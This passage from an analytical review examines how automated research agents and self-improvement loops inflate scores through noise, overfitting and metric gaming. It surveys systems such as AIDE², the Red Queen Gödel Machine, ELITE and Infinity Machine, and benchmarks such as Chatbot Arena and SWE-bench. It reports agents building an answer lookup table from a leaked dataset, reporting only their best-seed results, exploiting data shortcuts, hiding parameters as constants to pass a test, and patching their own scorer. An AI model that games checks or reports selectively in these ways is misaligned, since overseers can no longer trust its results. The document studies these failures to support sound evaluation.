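The worst case was on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. An agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. On a second task, the agents trained on a public file that contained the test questions. The other three cases were milder. In one, the agents started from a coding model that had probably seen the test problems. In the other two, they started from models that other people had trained for nearly the same task, which many engineers would consider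 sensible.

Newly written questions would have exposed the FinQA table immediately, but comparing validation and test scores would not have, because the agent had taken the answers to both the development and the test questions.

A false gain can pass a held-out test without any cheating. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. A formula that lowers predictions everywhere corrects those regions but does damage in boreal forests, which really do burn. In one run, the agent produced two versions of such a formula:

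| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

An agent that selects by overall score would take the aggressive version. New data from the same mix of regions would probably give similar averages, so a held-out set would not reveal the damage. After the agent had decided, Srinivasan and Paragiri had a separate language model review each candidate one region at a time, and this second model rejected the aggressive version.

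The researchers argue that the average ranked the two candidates in the wrong order. But they also treat the difference of 0.0007 as noise, so it seems more accurate to say that the average could not separate them. Treating such small differences as ties and then comparing results by region would have been enough here. Regional checks also need an allowance for noise, because with enough regions some will get worse by chance. The researchers say their clearest evidence is a single run.

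### Telling noise, overfitting and gaming apart

In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) uses *overfitting tax* to mean the loss from picking the top-scoring candidate when the evaluator is imperfect. This loss grows with the total number of candidates, so spreading the same number over more generations does not necessarily reduce it. This definition is broader than the earlier one because it applies whether or not true performance is still rising.

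It also combines causes that need different remedies. Repeated tests or more data reduce *noise*, the chance variation in the score. New examples reveal *overfitting* to the validation set, but metric gaming may remain after both remedies.

Researchers can separate these causes by scoring the same winning solution in several ways. In this invented example, the starting version scores 60 on every measure:

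| How the researchers score the winner | Score | Likely reason for the drop from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own report | 80 | |
| The same predictions, scored by outside code | 78 | Bug or false report |
| The same examples, after retraining with new random seeds | 75 | Luck in the training run |
| New examples from the same source | 70 | Luck in the examples, or overfitting |
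| A different measure of the goal | 66 | Gaming, or a poor measure |

The agent reported a gain of 20 points, of which six are real. The five points in the fourth row still combine the effects of luck and overfitting. To estimate each, the researchers can run a second search that tries the same number of candidates but gives the agent no scores to learn from, then pick the winner in the same way. If that winner loses three points on new examples, luck accounts for roughly three of the five points and overfitting for the other two. The split is approximate because the candidates in the two searches may vary by different amounts. The AIRA2 experiment already includes a suitable second search, in which every attempt starts from scratch.

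The six-model experiment and *FML-bench* both cover only the fourth row. The AIRA2 comparison changes the conditions of several rows at once. Its developers could find out which condition matters by fixing the data split but letting the agents keep scoring themselves.

Some systems try to control these errors during the search. *RobustSGPO* (2026), which evolves agent harnesses, runs each candidate and the current harness three times on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It accepts the candidate only if the average gain exceeds 0.05. This removes much of the noise, but the harness can still overfit the 30 validation tasks.

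*Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (2026) adds a second set of data to detect overfitting. The system stops if the search error keeps falling but the error on the second set does not. Because the second set also helps choose the result, the researchers keep a third set and use it only once. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that uses one set to diagnose errors, choose the winner and decide when to stop. Its developers acknowledge the risk of overfitting and recommend a separate set for the final report.

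Agents can also exploit noise to game the score. Akhbari describes exploits by the Automated Alignment Researcher, a team of nine AI agents that search for better training methods. Some agents privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Retraining with new seeds would show that the score was inflated, but someone would have to read the agents' records to learn that they had chosen it deliberately. Other agents found shortcuts in the data that worked equally well on the held-out examples, such as giving the most frequent answer to mathematics questions. Only the check in the last row of the table would expose these shortcuts, and it requires a second measure of the goal, which developers often don't have.

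## Hidden tests and evaluators that change with the agent

Testing a winner on new data reveals an inflated score only after the search has ended. AIRA2 hid the answers while its agents searched for a solution, and AIDE² applies the same idea to choosing the agent that does the searching. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents it judges. Searches with hidden answers or an evolving evaluator still select on a score, which may also drift away from what it is meant to measure.

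### One score for the agent and another for the loop

In the inner loop of AIDE², a research agent receives a working program and a metric to improve. It edits the program, reads a *public* score and repeats this until it uses up a fixed budget for language-model calls and running its solutions. It then chooses one solution to submit.

After the outer-loop agent rewrites the research agent's code, software runs the new version several times on every task in a fixed set and scores the solutions it hands in on *private* data. The agent's grade is the average over the T tasks:

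g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here r₁ is the private score of agent a's solution to the first task, and so on. A rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher. Every agent has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using a larger one.

Suppose agent A tries hundreds of small adjustments and submits the one with the best public score, while agent B prefers simpler solutions. A averages 0.90 on the public data and 0.70 on the private data, and B averages 0.85 and 0.78. A loop that selected on the public score would keep A and its habit of over-tuning, but AIDE² would keep B because it selects on the private score.

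According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had a better public score than the incumbent. Selecting on the public score instead of the private grade would therefore have accepted some of these rewrites. Part of the disagreement between the two measures must be noise, though, because two imperfect measurements will often rank nearly equal agents differently.

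### Eight days of rewriting

The main run began with AIDE0, a pared-down version of an existing research agent. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about 60% of the gain only brought the agent up to the level people had already reached. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

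The final grade is probably a little too high, because the published algorithm grades each agent once and never retests the incumbent. The seven accepted gains averaged 0.011, and the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

Four benchmarks that had no influence on the run give a better measure of progress. AIDE47 and AIDE85 are the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and the ranges are one standard error.

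| Benchmark | AIDE0 | AIDE47 | AIDE85 | Human-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-bench (average test gain, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

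AIDE85 beat AIDE0 on all four, so the loop did make a better research agent. AIDE85's lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The striking WeatherBench result comes from three runs on one task, improving the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes in every run, while AIDE0 and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. Further gains after step 47 are clear only on ALE-Bench.

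Shorter prompts probably explain much of the transfer. AIDE0 put the full history of its earlier attempts into its prompts, while AIDE85 includes only a short summary. By the end of a run, AIDE85's prompts were typically 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. When cost is the limit, shorter prompts allow more attempts on any task. AIDE85 also contains a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution was chosen.

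### Fewer kernels that were fast only in the test

The researchers also measured metric gaming on a kind of task that the loop had not used for selection. Each agent tried to speed up kernels from KernelBench, and the public test timed each kernel in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train three types of neural network. They counted a kernel as a case of gaming if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation and then either lost over half of that speed-up during training or crashed.

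| Agent | Share of 38 cases that counted as gaming | Number of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE0 | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE47 | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

Each case pairs one kernel with one training program. If the cases were independent, the drop from 21 to 12 would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Some cases may share a kernel, which would weaken the evidence further. All the evolved agents also come from one run. The difference of three cases between AIDE85 and the human-built agent could easily be due to chance.

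The measure also counts honest mistakes as gaming, since a kernel that crashes during training may just contain a bug. And an agent can lower its gaming rate by speeding up fewer kernels, because only kernels with an isolated speed-up can count.

The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One candidate is a sentence that AIDE85 adds to every prompt for writing code, reminding the model that a private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. If this sentence caused most of the drop, a person could have achieved much the same result by adding it to AIDE0 by hand, without any self-improvement. Running AIDE0 with the sentence added would be an easy way to test this. The private grade may still have contributed by making the loop more likely to keep such a sentence.

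All five researchers work at Weco AI, which built the human-made agent and uses it in production. The company benefits if its method looks effective and safe. Four of the five also worked on SpecBench, and the gaming measure follows its design. However, they published unflattering results, including the inconclusive ignition test and the two less productive runs. A replication by an outside group would be more useful than another 38 cases from this group.

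### The private grade is also a proxy

The private data are hidden from the research agents but not from the outer-loop agent, which reads the grades of all earlier versions and can inspect files from their evaluations. The private data are therefore validation data for the outer loop. The researchers accept this, so they also used outside benchmarks.

Overfitting should still be much slower at this level. The run produced fewer than 100 grades, and a rewrite can usually raise its grade only by changing how the agent works on a whole set of tasks. That leaves little room to fit particular private examples. But the private grade doesn't protect against a flaw that both scores share, such as a reward for length.

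The separation also failed once. For one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed. AIDE85 includes a patch that prevents this, and the researchers stress that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch makes the grade more accurate, but it presumably also raises the agent's own grade, because a partly working solution can now earn partial credit. The loop would also favour a harmful patch if it raised the agent's grade. A private scorer therefore needs to be out of the agents' reach, like the protected part of Eurisko's code.

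AIDE² therefore moves the proxy up a level. This seems worthwhile because the new proxy is harder to overfit and the gains carried over to other benchmarks, but the designers still have to choose a metric that tracks what they want.

### Replacing the judge during the search

Some goals, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no automatic test that could be hidden from the agent. A loop that improves a paper-writing agent therefore needs a learned judge, and the agent may learn to get its approval without writing better papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem with a fixed AI reviewer. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, although it agreed with human decisions on real papers only about 78% of the time.

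Their system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but each version in the archive contains evaluators as well as agents that do tasks. The search runs in *epochs*:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges all the task agents' work until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile the search produces new evaluators and tests them on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor is 100 papers, half of which human reviewers accepted.
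3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that the old evaluator influenced. It keeps the agents, their work and any scores from ordinary tests.

Without the erasure in step 4, the search would add together verdicts from judges with different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers, and its stricter successor accepts 12 of writer B's 20. A looks better, but the stricter reviewer might have accepted only 8 of A's papers. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking of agents.

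Erasing old scores requires extra evaluations, but the system limits them by rescoring old work only when the search returns to it. It also spaces out the epochs, so that the total number of evaluations doubles between the end of one epoch and the end of the next. Even if every change of evaluator required rescoring everything, a run of B evaluations would need at most 2B rescorings.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious. For an evaluator with S right and F wrong answers, it is the fifth percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents the range of plausible accuracies given those results. An evaluator that gets 9 of 10 cases right scores about 0.64, and one that gets 45 of 50 right scores about 0.80. This makes it hard for an evaluator to be promoted on a few lucky cases, but an evaluator can also be promoted by being tested on more cases, without being any more accurate.

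### What the error bound covers

Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the whole anchor. The system estimates Q from a limited number of tests, and η is the largest error in any candidate's estimate. The candidate with the highest estimate wins, so

Q(winner) ≥ estimate(winner) − η ≥ estimate(best candidate) − η ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η

The old evaluator is one of the candidates, so replacing it can lower Q by at most 2η. Suppose η is three points, the old evaluator has an exact score of 80 and an estimate of 77, and a new candidate has an exact score of 75 and an estimate of 78. The new candidate is chosen because its estimate is higher, even though its exact score is five points lower, which is within the limit of six. If the estimates were exact, no replacement could lower Q.

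The bound applies only to the cases in the anchor, not to new cases from the same source. If an evaluator's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 papers has a standard error of four percentage points, which η doesn't include. The search also reuses those 100 papers throughout the run. Iacob and colleagues limit the harm from this reuse by never showing validation results to the agent that writes the changes, so the information leaks mostly through selection.

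The anchor may also be a poor guide to the work the evaluator judges, because its papers are human-written and the writer's are machine-written. Reviewers from the baseline search, which kept its evaluators fixed, accepted AI-generated papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. This reward makes up a quarter of a successor's score and the anchor makes up the rest, so a new reviewer can now take over without doing better on the anchor.

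The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29 to 31% of the AI papers. It was 80% accurate on new human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewers selected without this reward and 88% for the baseline's. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones. Nobody checked whether the rejected AI papers deserved rejection.

### A coder that won by two tasks

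Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The evolving evaluator, a code reviewer, judged the coder's patches alongside the ordinary tests. The final coder solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline search.

The held-out set had only 28 tasks, so these figures represent 23 and 21 solved tasks, and each search ran once. At higher reasoning settings, the gap was two tasks and then one. On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine solved about 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline about 116. All these differences favour the new system, but none is large enough to rule out luck.

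The code reviewers also seem unlikely to have caused the improvement. The system had replaced the reviewer only three times before it produced the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the real tests and nearly all of those that passed, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer, which had by far the best anchor score, accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of passing ones.

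Shared code is a more likely explanation. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer, so an attempt to improve reviewing may have improved coding by accident.

### Papers and proofs without human judges

The writing experiment had a larger effect and a weaker measure. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer:

| AI reviewer | Accepted from the baseline writer | Accepted from the best co-evolved writer |
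| --- | --- | --- |
| An existing reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| A reviewer published with *Hyperagents* | 12% | 40% |
| The reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| The reviewer from the co-evolved writer's own search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer's search used about five times as many tokens as the baseline's, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline. Excluding the reviewer used in the writer's own search changes the averages to 25.7% and 43.7%, so the improvement isn't limited to that reviewer's scores.

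The result may still reflect only what pleases AI judges, since no human expert read the papers. Depending on the judge, the acceptance rate for the best writer's papers ranges from 5% to 86%, so the judges don't agree on what a good paper is. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and a more persuasive text would win more acceptances whether or not the science was any better.

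The proof-writing experiment shows possible drift between an agent and its judge more clearly. Three AI graders marked each agent's proofs for 20 Olympiad problems. For the baseline prover, each grader gave full marks to nine proofs. The graders also agreed on the totals for two other provers. But for the best co-evolved prover, the grader from its own search gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the two independent graders gave full marks to eight and nine.

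During the search, this prover earned credit only for proofs that its grader gave full marks, so it may have learned what that grader rewards. The grader's marks may also be accurate, since they matched human grades better than those of the other two graders on a separate test. Excluding that grader's marks, the prover averaged 4.03 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a hand-designed system.

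The Red Queen Gödel Machine also moves the proxy up a level, from the reviewer to the anchor that every reviewer must satisfy. The writer can no longer exploit one reviewer for the whole run, but the anchor relies on past decisions about papers, which are themselves an imperfect measure of quality. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to whatever its labels reward.

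### Agents that write and audit their own tests

An anchor requires people to supply the answers. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that can work without those answers, as long as a program can check the result. Given only a general goal, one agent picks an open problem and writes the program that will score solutions, and it must also supply at least four test cases with known results. Protected software runs these cases, and then a second agent tries to build invalid solutions that the scoring program accepts. After the search, a third agent, which never sees the scoring program, writes its own checker and tests the winning solution.

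The first of three such runs searched for the largest possible set of code words that can still be told apart after two deletions. The first agent had cited 215 words as the record, but the auditor found a public solution with 223. Without this correction, the run could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as a new record.

In the second run, every check missed a scoring error. The aim was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparisons, but the agent had reversed the score range, so solutions that used more comparisons scored higher. The known record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, a worse solution with 186 scored 1.0, and a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364.

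The checks missed the mistake because they tested whether the scoring program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave better solutions higher scores. The program correctly rejected all 23 invalid solutions the auditor tried. Comparing the scores of two valid solutions of known quality would have exposed the mistake. People make this mistake too. Ganesan had reversed a score range in the same way on a chip-design task. The error did no harm in the second run because no agent found a better solution. All three runs tied the existing records.

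In earlier projects where Ganesan wrote the tests, agents gamed them four times, usually within one round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. One agent found a network with five adjustable parameters, and another then claimed to have one with a single parameter. The second agent had rewritten the other four as fixed constants in the code, which the test did not count. In two of the four cases, the agents described the exploit in their own notes or reports, so reading these is an easy way to catch some gaming.

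The Infinity Machine provides almost no evidence about self-improvement, because the only change its system wrote for itself never took effect. The change added four pieces of advice to the agents' instructions and raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944, but it doubled the cost, and the system's gate rejected it.

### Loops that drop the score

If every score can drift, a loop might do better without one. Darzi and colleagues partly replaced the score with a formula that ranked edits before testing, but its predictions correlated only weakly with measured results, at 0.18 to 0.34.

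Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop. In each generation of their ELITE system, a language model proposes seven improvements to a coding agent and builds each one separately. It then reads the code of all the versions that run, decides which changes fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes basic checks, such as whether it starts and can call its tools.

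Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that select by score, running all three on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two score-based systems guided their searches by results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The last two rows each show a single run of a modified version of ELITE that chooses one of the seven variants instead of combining them.

| System | The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
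| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, choosing one variant by its score on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE, choosing one variant by a language model's opinion | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |

The first four rows suggest that selecting by score mostly improves performance on the benchmark used for selection, since the two score-based systems gained over 26 points on the tasks they used and almost nothing elsewhere. In the last two rows, however, a variant chosen without scores transferred about as poorly as one chosen by score, so ELITE's advantage may come mainly from combining several changes. Transfer failed less clearly with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 points on Polyglot.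 In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot.

ELITE still depends on a language model's judgment of which changes look useful. If that model rates elaborate but unhelpful code as useful, nothing in the loop corrects the error. The basic checks also matter, because without them the final agents were worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

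The checks can't detect a program that runs but works badly. In one run, five new agents passed the checks one after another, but performance fell twice. The first of the five solved 81.7% of the Pro tasks, while one of the seven variants built in the same generation solved only 3.3%. The other four added five points in total. Ren and colleagues discovered the two drops only when they ran the benchmark after the search ended.

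## Benchmark chasing by the machine learning field

Ren and colleagues could see the two drops in ELITE's performance only because someone else had built a benchmark they could run. Most machine learning research depends on such shared benchmarks, and the field as a whole works like a slow improvement loop. Many teams produce variants and score them on public benchmarks, and other teams copy the ones that score best. Each round takes months instead of minutes, but the field has been selecting on shared scores for decades, far longer than any self-improving agent has.

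### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers against the same few public test sets. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for these benchmarks. Scores fell on the new images, but classifiers that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

A fall in scores can mean that the field has overfitted the old images, or just that the new images are harder. Comparing early and recent classifiers helps to tell these apart, as in this invented example:

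| Classifier | Old test set | New test set, if its images are harder | New test set, if the field has overfitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Later | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| Recent | 90% | 82% | 74% |

If the field has overfitted, the gap between scores on the old and new images grows from 1 point for the older classifier to 16 for the recent one, because the recent one comes from many more rounds of selection on the old images. If the new images are just harder, every score drops by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues' results looked more like the effect of harder images. A steady gap isn't proxy drift, because it doesn't widen as selection continues.

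In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied competition leaderboards. On Kaggle, contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the final ranking uses the rest, so comparing the two scores provides a check for overfitting in every contest. Bertran and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that gains on heavily reused benchmarks largely carry over to new data.

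Their explanation is that successful strategies have short descriptions, but they also cite work that points to limits on how researchers behave and which models they consider. For example, if most teams submit versions of the same few networks, their entries will get many of the same images right, so a thousand such entries offer far fewer chances of a lucky fit than a thousand unrelated ones.

The history is reassuring about reusing a test set, but less so about biases that a new test set shares with the old one, or about leaked questions, which were not a concern for classifiers trained on a fixed set of images.

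### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no fixed questions to memorize. A user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard's method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

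*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organizers let a few companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 models in a single month before it released Llama 4.

If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will be about two standard errors too high. This is ordinary regressional Goodhart, and votes that arrive after the release should gradually correct it. Later votes won't correct for a preference that voters share, so a variant that wins because it flatters people will probably keep winning. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use.

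The companies also receive data from the contests their models enter. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of it. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

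Singh and colleagues describe the overall result as overfitting to Arena instead of improvement in general quality, but the training experiment supports only part of this claim. A model trained on Arena prompts should do better on similar prompts, and training on real people's questions may well make it more useful to them. The experiment shows that a company with more Arena data can rank higher without a better method, which makes the ranking a poor guide to which company builds better models.

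Once a model is removed, its old results may not be comparable with those of the models that remain, because it is no longer matched against new opponents or tested on new kinds of prompt. The organizers had listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had quietly stopped appearing.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and explain that the project began when their own model seemed to appear in too few contests. They mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the best score would be only about 0.85 standard errors too high. Publishing all the scores would also let readers correct for this themselves.

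### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, the field usually replaces it with a harder one. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* after models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. They also kept some questions private to check for overfitting.

SWE-bench has been replaced twice. The original has 2,294 problems, and solutions are graded with tests from the project each problem comes from. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people checked, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026, when the top systems scored near 80%, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified.

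*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) summarizes an audit in which OpenAI's evaluators examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, including tests that rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

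The flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct solution that differed from the reference, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, so a system at 80% would have little room for real progress. The audit's 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because it covered only problems the model had trouble with.

Flawed problems make up a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems are impossible as written. These account for 36% of failures when models solve 80% of the sound problems, and 69% when models solve 95%. At that stage, the easiest way to score higher may be to know what a faulty test accepts, for instance by remembering the reference solution. The score becomes least reliable for the strongest models, which people most want to compare.

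Humanity's Last Exam had similar trouble well before models reached high scores. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's creators partly replicated this finding and have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they regularly correct and extend.

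SWE-bench Verified's successor, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is not publicly available. Leading models solved roughly 23% of its problems at release, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this difference reflects Pro's longer and harder problems, but conclude that Verified scores depended materially on how companies had trained their models and on quirks of the testing setup.

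That may be true, but the comparison can't show the size of the effect, because the source of the code and the difficulty of the problems both changed. To find out how much of the old progress was real, someone would need to build new problems of the same difficulty from private code, as Recht and colleagues did with images. Developers have less reason to pay for this than for a harder test, since remeasuring last year's models doesn't help them build better ones.

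Landgrebe and Smith go further and use these failures to support their argument that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. But a faulty benchmark leaves a model's ability unknown, so it isn't evidence that the ability is missing.

The successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, is already becoming a less reliable measure of progress. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, two loops that selected on SWE-bench Pro tasks improved greatly on those tasks but barely improved on other benchmarks.

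### Easy questions and very long tasks

Besides adding harder questions, researchers can make a worn-out test useful again by checking whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

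The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and variations, the same models averaged 85.8%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The stricter measure is still useful because it separates the models again. The top five were within two points on a single try, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on the stricter measure. With 136 families, a score near 86% has a standard error of about three points, so the range is too wide to be mostly noise.

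*Humanity's First Exam* is less useful as an estimate of how often models fail at everyday questions. To qualify, an original question had to produce at least one wrong answer when five models from early 2026 tried it four times each. This filter selects questions that models are weak on, but also some that a model missed by chance. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still meet this requirement 46% of the time.

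Repeated runs can separate models on difficult work too. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had first-run scores too close to tell apart on 25 solvable problems. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs.

Measuring the most capable agents is harder because they can now do tasks that take people days. The evaluation organization METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for a year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly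 seven working weeks. METR would then have to pay skilled people for weeks at a time to find out how long each task takes, or rely on estimates.

METR has also added tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning has worked best where software can check the answer, so a benchmark with only such tasks may overstate progress on the rest of research. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

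### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Some measures of progress need no questions at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing AI developers by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

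loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The machine learning company Weights & Biases says that OpenAI already relied on such private data when it developed GPT-4.5, because gains on public benchmarks increasingly came from memorization. Loss also doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors, and every token of the sample contributes to it.

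*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures for the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

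Loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. This was the main objection in Anthropic's reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
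| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but its index was 12 points below o3's. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Here ability rose while the proxy barely changed, whereas in most cases in earlier sections the score rose faster than true performance. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that by this measure OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

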